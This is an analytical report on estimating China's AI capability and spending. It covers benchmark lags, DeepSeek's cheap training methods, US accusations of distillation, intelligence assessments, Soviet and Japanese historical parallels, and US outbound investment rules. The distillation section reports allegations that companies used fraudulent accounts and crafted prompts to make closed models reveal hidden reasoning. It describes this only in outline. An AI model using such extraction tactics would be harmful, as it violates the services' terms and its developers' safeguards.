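On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12 times as high. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only two months. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics contests, at 96 per cent, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI built and kept private. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them. But it gave each of the five fields equal weight, so a single cyber benchmark, on which V4 did poorly, counts as much as all three mathematics contests.

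Private tests matter because a developer may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The article also warns that tests may overstate the gap if outside companies that host Chinese models run them badly. CAISI ran V4 itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

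Other estimates compare different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | Best publicly released Chinese and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on a general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimates cover open-weight models, so they would include an American open-weight model and exclude a Chinese closed one. The leader on its cyber index, however, is a Chinese model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). An earlier Epoch estimate put the general lag at three months, but the one-month change since then is too small to call a trend.

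A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score of an American model only 3.4 months older. But by then the best American model scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

The House committees that investigated Chinese models think the cyber gap is smaller than Epoch estimates. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The committees' chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cyber. Their evidence concerns one skill, while Epoch's index combines several tests, so both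 could be right.

None of these lags can be converted into an estimate of spending. A developer four months behind may have spent nearly as much as the leader, or far less if it found cheaper methods or learned from the leader's models.

### Cheaper methods

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The model is split into many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, also 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. An analyst who tested V3 and assumed that DeepSeek used Meta's methods would have put the training cost at about $62 million instead of $5.6 million.

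DeepSeek saved more by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computing time than longer ones. It also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. This was especially valuable on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly.

A cheap final training run may follow expensive research into how to lower its cost, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes that research. Once DeepSeek had published its methods, competitors could copy them without repeating all the experiments. Two laboratories with equally good models may therefore have spent very different amounts.

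### Learning from rivals' models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. If they distil a competitor's model, they can gain abilities that the competitor paid to develop. An analyst who infers spending from capability will then overestimate what the distilling developer spent.

The White House accused mostly China-based groups of distilling US AI models in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies claimed that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late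 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The agencies alleged that the companies opened fraudulent accounts, bought access through resellers that hid where requests came from, and wrote prompts to make models reveal reasoning that their developers keep hidden. They also claimed that MiniMax switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Claims this specific probably come from American developers' account records or secret intelligence, but press accounts of the advisory mention no records that outsiders could check.

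The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role was that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that the government could have known about the companies' actions without directing them.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading, because it omits the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. Most of the American models that they accused DeepSeek of distilling, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after December 2024. DeepSeek can't have used those to train the version of V3 whose cost it published, though it could have used them for later versions. Only some of the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have been used for that version.

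Paying for the data would have added little to DeepSeek's costs in any case. Even 10 billion tokens at $15 per million would cost only $150,000, less than 3 per cent of $5.6 million. The American companies spent far more building the models that produced the data. That spending doesn't belong in DeepSeek's accounts, but it may help explain how DeepSeek built such a capable model for so little money.

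China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless, defended distillation as a neutral and common technique, and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The article includes no response to the claims about fraudulent accounts.

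The charge of double standards is only partly fair. Anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own hardware, whereas the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of breaking the terms of closed services. But if American companies distil Chinese models, the capabilities of the resulting models are an equally poor guide to what the companies spent, even if the distillation is permitted.

### Does Chinese progress rest on extraction?

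The House committees concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. DeepSeek's technical report is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The report describes in detail how DeepSeek divided the model into experts, reduced the memory it needs and trained it with 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek could not have learned these methods by distilling a closed model, because such a model's answers don't reveal how its developer did these things.

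The amounts of training data support the same conclusion. V3's main training used nearly 1,500 times as many tokens as the 10 billion in the example above. DeepSeek claims that V3, before any post-training, was the strongest open base model available.

But DeepSeek wrote the report, and had good reason not to mention data it wasn't allowed to use. A small amount of data can also matter a great deal. Post-training took only 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours, but DeepSeek credits it with a notable improvement in reasoning. The company says the data for this came from its own R1 model. If the agencies are right that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of American models, V3 may have acquired some of those models' capabilities through R1.

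NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from the University of Virginia, proposes testing how much distillation contributes by distilling different models into newly trained ones and measuring how much they improve. Analysts could also look for traces of the original model's phrasing in the new model's output. NSDPI thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation, but based this on the company's incentives and the methods available, not on such an experiment.

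Large-scale extraction probably took place. It may explain much of the recent progress in the skills that the agencies say the companies targeted, such as reasoning and using software, but it poorly explains how DeepSeek learned to train large models so cheaply. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. A persistent lag would be consistent with his account, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

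### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The V3 report also contained evidence of a model that DeepSeek had not yet released. The company wrote in December 2024 that it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, but it did not release R1 until 20 January 2025. Until then, anyone who judged DeepSeek only by its released models would have underestimated it.

R1 came out a few weeks later, but some models are never released. A developer may abandon a training run that went badly, keep a model for its own researchers, or build one for a military customer. If it spends $100 million on a failed model and then $6 million on a successful one, outsiders see only the successful one. CAISI's eight-month gap is between public releases. Laboratories in both countries can hold models back, so the gap between their best models could be larger or smaller.

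China may also close more of its models to foreigners. The House committees' chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. If it did so, foreign analysts could no longer count those models' parameters or test them on their own hardware. If the measured lag then grew, analysts would not know whether Chinese developers had fallen behind or had stopped sharing their best work.

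## Intelligence agencies and their record

Secret intelligence could fill some of the gaps in the public evidence about Chinese AI. An engineer spying for a foreign agency could describe a model that a laboratory is keeping to itself. Intercepted messages could reveal whether the national AI fund has an undisclosed veto at DeepSeek, or who owns a stake that a partner holds on their behalf. A stolen plan could show what the PLA intends to buy next year, which contract awards cannot show.

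Stolen information can still be wrong. Chinese officials have been under pressure to raise research spending, so they may exaggerate it in confidential provincial reports just as they would in public ones. A stolen plan may also be authentic but never receive funding.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much the agencies know, because they see only what officials choose to release or leak. In September 2026 China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). Confirmation from secret sources would be valuable, since a public article can't prove that its author means it. But the official may have relied on conversations with diplomats instead, and readers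 can't check.

Agencies may also know more about unreleased models than they can say publicly. If an agency had a source inside a Chinese laboratory, publishing what it learned could expose the source.

### The 2026 threat assessment

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to report on worldwide threats every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment* published in March (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) devotes about one of its 34 pages to a section on AI. The agencies call China the United States' most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to become the global leader by 2030. They attribute its rapid adoption of AI to a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and partnerships abroad. In the chapter on Asia, they add that China is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

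The assessment's only reference to Chinese spending on AI is the phrase "government funding". The agencies give no total, trend or breakdown, although they do give figures for other subjects, such as the number of missiles that could threaten the United States (more than 3,000 now and more than 16,000 by 2035) and North Korea's income from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime (at least $1 billion a year). They also write that China and several other powers are investing billions of dollars in quantum computing.

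The agencies may still have a classified estimate of Chinese AI spending. In the foreword they offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, and the public document focuses on threats in the next year, for which a budget total may matter little. But the public document does not help anyone choose between the estimates of Chinese spending in open sources. China had announced its 2030 goal long before the document was published.

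AI features far more prominently in the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment than in the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2025 the agencies described a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to make China the most influential AI power by 2030. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* attributes much the same description to the 2026 assessment, where it doesn't appear. The extra attention may reflect new intelligence about China, or it may equally reflect the growing interest in AI everywhere else in Washington.

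### What presidents have asked the agencies to find out

The agencies' instructions have broadened since 2024, though the published ones still don't mention a rival's spending. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued in October, was mainly defensive. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reports that the memorandum made competitors' operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority. Its section on foreign intelligence threats gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify such operations, which they could do without learning how much a Chinese laboratory spends.

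The same memorandum did call for an economic comparison. It gave the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, 180 days to assess the competitive advantage of America's private AI companies. The assessment could cover chips, skilled workers, computing, electricity and the availability of capital. However, it was a one-time exercise, due in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

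President Trump's administration focused more on the rivals themselves. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that it recommended that several agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. That wording covers DeepSeek's next model but is less suited to factory robots and the other practical uses of AI that Chinese policymakers favour.

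In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with a much wider one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, applications and policies that threaten American national security, economic security or competitiveness. It defines these technologies to include chips, data centres, cloud services, data and models.

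The public text doesn't list funding among the topics to study. An analyst could still reasonably study it, because subsidies are a policy and can affect competitiveness. The agencies may also have more specific instructions in a classified annex, which was due by early September. The public text sets no deadline for the work on foreign AI, though it sets deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many other tasks, including faster purchasing of AI models. It also requires the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, where appropriate.

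Later in 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI strategy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The name refers to AI in general, because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to call AI of any capability "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the risks of excessive regulation. The article doesn't list rivals' spending on AI among those subjects.

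### Proposals for a permanent office

Some American researchers and politicians want a permanent office to compare countries' strength in AI and other technologies. In 2020 researchers at Georgetown's CSET proposed a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology, mostly from open sources. In June 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced the Global Technology Leadership Act, which would have set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis with access to both intelligence and commercial data. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025, and NSPM-11 does not create such an office.

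The rest of the evidence about China shows why a permanent staff would be useful. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and NIST each study the part of Chinese AI that their own duties require, and none of them has to combine the findings. A permanent staff could keep old copies of company records and settle on definitions. It could also check which earlier estimates were wrong, which a task force with a 120-day deadline can't do.

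Opponents can reply that the agencies already have analysts who study foreign technology, and that another office would compete with them for the few people who read Chinese and understand chips. If the office published an official estimate of Chinese AI spending, politicians would probably quote it without its range, and other agencies would find it awkward to disagree. And if the office relied on secret evidence, outsiders couldn't check its work the way they can check Epoch's chip counts or Georgetown's budget estimates.

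An office that published its methods and let other agencies dissent would avoid some of these problems. It would still have figures that it couldn't compare, as the CIA found when it tried to measure Soviet military spending.

### Counting the Soviet military budget

The Soviet government published a single figure for defence each year, about 17 billion roubles in the mid-1970s. Western analysts thought it far too low for the forces they could see, so the CIA built its own estimate. Its analysts used satellite photographs, intercepted signals and other intelligence to count ships, aircraft, missiles and troops. They estimated the cost of building each weapon in the United States and paying each soldier at American rates, then added running costs and an estimate for research. The total was what the United States would have had to spend to reproduce the Soviet effort.

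That total was in dollars, so it couldn't show how heavily the military weighed on the Soviet economy. To measure that, the CIA needed costs in roubles. It had Soviet prices for some items, and for many others it converted the dollar costs using ratios worked out from a limited sample of goods.

Comparing the two countries in either currency is difficult because each tends to use more of what is cheap at home. Suppose one country has 4 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft, and the other has 2 million soldiers and 2,000 aircraft. The prices in the table are invented.

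| Prices used | One soldier | One aircraft | Side with more soldiers | Side with more aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | $20,000 | $20 million | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Soviet | 2,000 roubles | 20 million roubles | 28 billion roubles | 44 billion roubles |

Which of two countries appears to spend more on defence can depend on whose prices are used, even when both calculations are correct. In the late 1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet defence effort, costed in dollars, was 40 to 50 per cent larger than American defence spending. The economist Franklyn Holzman objected that this exaggerated the Soviet lead because it valued millions of poorly paid conscripts at American wages. The CIA acknowledged the problem and also made comparisons in roubles, which showed a smaller Soviet lead.

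In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. It had believed that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of the Soviet Union's national product, and now put the share at 11 to 13 per cent. The agency revised its estimate because new evidence, some of it from secret sources, showed that the same weapons cost far more roubles than analysts had assumed. This meant that the Soviet defence industry must be much less efficient than they had thought.

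The revision barely changed the estimate in dollars, and the Soviet forces were almost the same as before. If anything, the revision was evidence of weakness, because the Soviet economy was giving up twice as much as previously thought to support those forces. But a careless reader could take it to mean that the Soviet Union had become twice as strong.

The CIA also had trouble estimating how fast Soviet defence spending was growing. For years it reported growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year. In 1983 it told Congress that growth since 1976 had been closer to 2 per cent and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. The Pentagon's intelligence agency disagreed with the revised estimate.

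In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, several times the figure his government had been publishing but still well below the CIA's estimate. The announcement vindicated those who had refused to believe the old budgets. At the time, the CIA put military spending at about 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet national product, while some Soviet economists and Western critics thought it was 20 per cent or more. Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist, argued that the CIA had overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, which would make its figure for the military share too low even if its estimate of military spending was right. Holzman thought the agency had overestimated military spending.

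Noel Firth and James Noren, who had worked on the estimates at the CIA, defended much of the work in *Soviet Defense Spending* (1998). Their case is strongest for the counts of weapons and troops, which analysts could check against new photographs and later against arms control data. The burden of military spending on the Soviet economy may be impossible to calculate exactly, because officials set prices by decree and subsidised the materials that went into weapons. Even a complete set of Soviet accounts would not show the true cost of the forces.

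Epoch estimates Chinese computing power in a similar way, starting with chips and data centres and then working out the cost. The Soviet case suggests trusting the chip counts more than the cost estimates. If Epoch learned that Huawei's chips cost $40,000 each instead of $20,000, its estimate of Chinese spending on them would double, but China would have no more computing power. The higher figure would still matter for judging how long China could afford the effort.

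Analysts can learn less about capability from even an accurate count of chips than they could from a count of missiles, because AI capability depends so much on the developer's methods.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The CIA had to work around Soviet secrecy, but foreign governments could study Japan's Fifth Generation computer project openly because the Japanese explained it at international conferences. In October 1981 researchers backed by Japan's trade and industry ministry, MITI, announced a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The machines would run many logical deductions in parallel instead of doing ordinary arithmetic faster. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, began the work in 1982 with engineers on loan from the big electronics companies.

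Foreigners had good reason to take Japan's plans seriously. In the late 1970s its trade ministry, MITI, had organised a joint research project on chips, and Japanese companies then overtook American ones in memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might dominate computing, and urged the United States to respond.

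Governments responded quickly. Britain launched the Alvey programme in 1983, with about £350 million from government and industry over five years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. American computer companies had already formed a research consortium, MCC, and the European Community began a large programme, ESPRIT, in 1984. All of these efforts had motives besides fear of Japan. DARPA wanted military systems such as self-driving vehicles, and European officials were at least as worried about IBM.

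The Japanese government spent just over $400 million on the Fifth Generation over ten years. DARPA's programme alone cost more than twice as much. ICOT built working parallel machines, the largest with hundreds of processors, and wrote a programming language for them. It also trained many researchers. But the computers couldn't converse or translate as the early plans had promised, and industry had little use for them. Ordinary processors had improved so fast that specialised machines for logic no longer offered much advantage. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

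Rivals were alarmed mainly because they assumed that MITI had chosen the right technology, so better intelligence on its budget would not have prevented the mistake. To judge the threat correctly, they needed people who could say whether logic programming would lead to useful AI, and experts disagreed about that at the time. As with DeepSeek later, the result depended more on the choice of method than on the amount spent.

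The foreign programmes weren't necessarily a waste. DARPA's money supported parallel computing, speech recognition and autonomous vehicles, all of which turned out to matter. A government that misjudges its rival can still fund good research, but it would have done better to choose that research on its merits. Britain's programme followed Japan's more closely in some areas, including logic programming, and took on the same risks there.

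### How China studies foreign technology

China has a much larger system than the United States for collecting open information about foreign technology. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) dates from 1956 and reports to the science ministry. It gathers foreign journals, patents, conference papers and reports, and analyses them for officials and researchers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the armed forces each have their own information service, and many provinces and industries run institutes as well. In *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi count more than 400 major institutes by the mid-1980s.

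Chinese specialists have long considered open sources good enough for most purposes. Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who wrote a 1991 handbook on collecting defence technology information, thought that such sources could meet about 80 per cent of the need. Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argued in a 2021 CSET study that China turns to open sources first, while American agencies treat them mainly as a supplement to secret intelligence. They supported an American analysis centre because of that contrast.

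This work also takes place outside these institutes. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analyzes Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 and how it replaced Biden's. It appeared on a Fudan University page on 24 June 2026, less than three weeks after Trump signed the memorandum.

Open collection also makes theft easier. A scan of patents and papers can show which American laboratory has solved a problem, and a spy or hacker can then go after the details. The White House claimed in 2024 that America's competitors had used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage to obtain American science. But reading a published paper is not theft, and most of what an institute like ISTIC does would be normal work for a technical library.

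The public record shows that foreign programmes have influenced Chinese priorities, but it seldom shows which institute's report influenced a decision. In March 1986, when the United States was pursuing missile defence in space and Europe had begun a joint technology programme, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping proposing that China track foreign strategic technologies. Deng approved the proposal within days, and the resulting 863 Program funded Chinese high technology for three decades. China's 2017 national AI plan opens with the statement that the leading developed countries had made AI a strategic priority and were issuing plans for it.

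Countries that watch their rivals closely can also copy their mistakes. China's 863 Program included research on intelligent computers, and its early goals owed a good deal to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The information institutes could report what Japan was attempting, but engineers had to decide that China shouldn't follow. Chinese computer scientists came to doubt Japan's approach and turned to more conventional parallel machines, which led to the Dawning series of supercomputers in the 1990s.

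## Rules on investing in a rival's AI companies

The US government also learns about Chinese AI companies from the Americans who invest in them. Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury has banned some of these investments and required investors to report others. The reports usually describe individual stakes in more detail than deal databases do. But in October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning most private American investment in Chinese AI, which would also end the reporting.

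### The rules in force

President Biden ordered the US programme on outbound investment in August 2023. It covers investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), officials don't review each deal, although they do when foreigners buy sensitive American companies. Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, require a notice or don't apply. A notice is due within 30 days of completion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026), so the Treasury may not learn of an investment until the Chinese company has the money.

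According to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), the rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, to organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. An American company also has duties when a foreign business it controls makes an investment. The target must be a *covered foreign person*, meaning a company tied to a listed country and active in a listed technology. Covered deals include buying shares, lending money on terms that resemble ownership, forming joint ventures and building new operations in China. Americans may still buy shares on a stock exchange and invest up to $2 million in an investment fund as limited partners.

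For AI, the treatment depends on what a system is for and how much computing its developer used to train it. The law firm Pillsbury lists these tests:

| Test | Ban | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Designed exclusively, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed partly for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |
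| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

If a company's AI meets none of these tests, Americans can invest in it without telling the Treasury.

### How the thresholds work

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a commercial chatbot with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is 60 times the threshold for a notice but 60 per cent of the threshold for a ban, so an American venture fund could buy a stake and report it afterwards. If the developer used 17 trillion tokens, the total would pass the ban threshold of 10²⁵ and the fund could not invest. The Treasury's proposal would bar the purchase in both cases.

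DeepSeek's V3 model shows that the compute threshold can be a poor measure of capability. By the same calculation, V3's main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which alone would have required a notice but not triggered a ban. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a Chinese company had built Llama, the rules would have barred Americans from investing in that company, even though Llama performed no better than V3.

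Investors could also get the calculation wrong by counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion used for each token. They would get 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly conclude that the model was over the limit. Even with the right number of parameters, investors have to trust the developer's figure for the amount of training text.

### The 2025 statute and the proposed rule

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which runs for seven years. The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the listed countries, along with Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, whose government no longer exists. Sanctions already bar most American investment in the other four, so the rules still mainly affect investment in China.

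The act also authorises $150 million for the Treasury in each of two fiscal years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with a budget of about $45 million for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. Congress still has to appropriate the money, but the sum suggests lawmakers expect much more enforcement.

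The Treasury's proposed rule, published on 26 October 2026, would prohibit covered investments in any covered foreign person that develops any AI system, regardless of its capabilities or purpose. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as the September executive order requires. Congress did not require such a broad ban. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), the act lets the Treasury set technical limits for both banned and reportable AI, but the Treasury chose to ban investment in all of it.

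The definitions further broaden the ban. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an AI system would include any application that runs on a model, as well as AI-enabled robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. A company that "enhances or extends" someone else's model would count as a developer, and so might a holding company that sets the strategy for an affiliate's AI work. The only explicit exception is for companies that use an off-the-shelf system internally and non-commercially.

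The table shows what would change for an American fund that buys shares privately in various Chinese companies.

| Chinese company | Rules in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a commercial chatbot trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations | Notice | Ban |
| Start-up with a customer-service model trained with 10²² operations | Neither | Ban |
| Maker of AI-controlled factory robots | Notice | Ban |
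| App company that builds an agent on another firm's unmodified model | Usually neither | Ban |
| Developer of AI for the military | Ban | Ban |
| Company that uses a bought-in model only for internal, non-commercial work | Neither | Neither |

The fourth row resembles the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins whose AI agent ran on other companies' models. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in it, and Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) says the current rules cover a company that uses third-party models only if it substantially modifies those models. The Treasury's proposal would remove that limit and also cover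 companies whose main business is in China, even if their headquarters are elsewhere.

Under the proposal, Americans could still buy listed shares as long as they didn't get unusual rights over the company's management. They could buy shares in Zhipu or MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange, unless some other rule stopped them, but not a private stake in a much smaller rival. Holland & Knight explain that the exception for investments of $50,000 or less covers only reportable deals. Since the proposal has no reportable AI deals, even a $10,000 private stake in a Chinese AI developer would be illegal. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, describe the exception more broadly, writing that the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000.

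The ban would not be retroactive. An American fund that already owned part of a Chinese developer could keep its shares, but it couldn't join the next funding round unless it had made a binding commitment earlier.

The ban could still become narrower. The Treasury accepted comments until 7 December 2026 and asked in particular for alternatives to its approach to AI. The act calls for a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the 2025 rules remain in force until the new ones take effect.

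### Why the Treasury wants to drop the thresholds

The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" is now enough to distinguish advanced models. Another National Law Review article explains that developers increasingly improve models in ways that training compute doesn't capture well, such as using synthetic data and new post-training methods. The Treasury also says that a system's uses have become harder to separate. For example, the same general-purpose model can write software for a bank or an army.

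The comparison of V3 with Llama supports the Treasury's point about compute, as does the improvement DeepSeek reported from V3's very brief post-training. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) had already warned that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model.

But there are alternatives to a total ban, even if the threshold is poor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. The Treasury's programme has no such second step because officials don't review individual deals, so the compute threshold alone has determined whether some investments were legal.

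The Treasury could have lowered the limit for a ban to 10²⁴ operations, which would have covered V3, though more efficient training methods would eventually have made that limit obsolete too. It could also have required notice of every investment in Chinese AI and banned only those with a military or surveillance purpose. Officials would have learned more about the industry without measuring anyone's training compute, but they would have had to allow investments in some very capable commercial developers.

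Officials could instead measure capability directly, as NIST already does for Chinese models. But NIST needs a finished model to test, and venture investors often buy into companies that have not released one. Officials would also have to choose a score at which the ban begins and raise it as models improve.

A total ban is much easier to apply to companies that obviously develop AI. An investor in DeepSeek wouldn't need to know how many tokens it used, and DeepSeek couldn't escape the ban by training more cheaply. The ban would be harder to apply to companies on the edge of the industry. For example, if a private television maker added voice control based on someone else's model, its investors would have to decide whether it had extended the model or merely put it in a product. The National Law Review article describes this question as unresolved.

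The Treasury would therefore replace a measurement problem with a classification problem. Classification is also hard, as Georgetown's CSET found when it looked for Chinese AI companies that investment databases had not labelled as AI companies. An investor who relied on those labels could easily buy into a company that the Treasury considers an AI developer.

### What happens to the information

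The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notices from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals in the programme's first 21 months. The total covers both chips and AI, so the number for AI alone is presumably smaller.

That is about 57 notices a year, which matches the yearly average of AI deals with American investors that CSET counted between 2015 and 2021. The two figures measure different things, so the match does not mean that American investment has held steady. CSET counted each funding round once and left out chips, whereas several Americans in the same round may each have to file a notice. The notices also leave out exempt deals, which investors do not have to report, and banned deals, which should not take place.

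Some investors also fail to report. The Treasury imposed the programme's first penalty, a $200,000 fine, on Amidi, the parent company of the Silicon Valley start-up accelerator Plug and Play. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had bought a stake in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that makes AI for robots, in April 2025. The stake cost only $92,478, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026).

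The Treasury discovered the investment through its own monitoring, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). If officials can find a stake that small, they may not depend heavily on notices. But one success doesn't show how many deals they have missed. Finding a fund's name among a company's shareholders is also easier than learning what the fund paid or what it knows about the company's technology.

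Under the proposal, the Treasury would stop receiving notices about AI investments once the ban took effect. Investors who obeyed the ban would have no new private stakes to report, and those who broke it would have good reason to hide theirs. The Treasury would still receive notices about some chip investments, but these would reveal little about the companies that train models.

The proposal would give the Treasury other ways to get information. Anyone could confidentially submit evidence that a foreign company is a covered foreign person, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). Parties could also ask the Treasury whether their deal would be illegal, but only after putting its main terms in a binding document. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says the act also directs the Treasury to set up a process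 to find deals that investors should have reported but didn't.

Tips are a poor substitute for notices because tipsters choose what to reveal. A competitor might accuse a rival to scare off its investors, while a small company with no enemies might never come to the Treasury's attention. A notice is less likely to be malicious, since it describes the investor's own deal. But tips are much more likely than notices to expose people who are trying to hide something.

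The Treasury would also pass information to investors. If it had told a fund that a company might be developing AI, it would consider whether the fund had taken this into account before investing. The act lets the Treasury publish a database of covered foreign persons, but it does not plan to do so for now. Without one, investors would have to trace ownership and control themselves, and Chinese company records have become harder to use from abroad.

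Congress could also lose a source of evidence. The House Select Committee on the CCP got some of its best evidence from American venture firms. If the ban works, few Americans will have recent inside knowledge of Chinese AI companies to share with a future committee. This loss is hard to weigh against the ban's benefits, because outsiders can't see the notices or how officials have used them.

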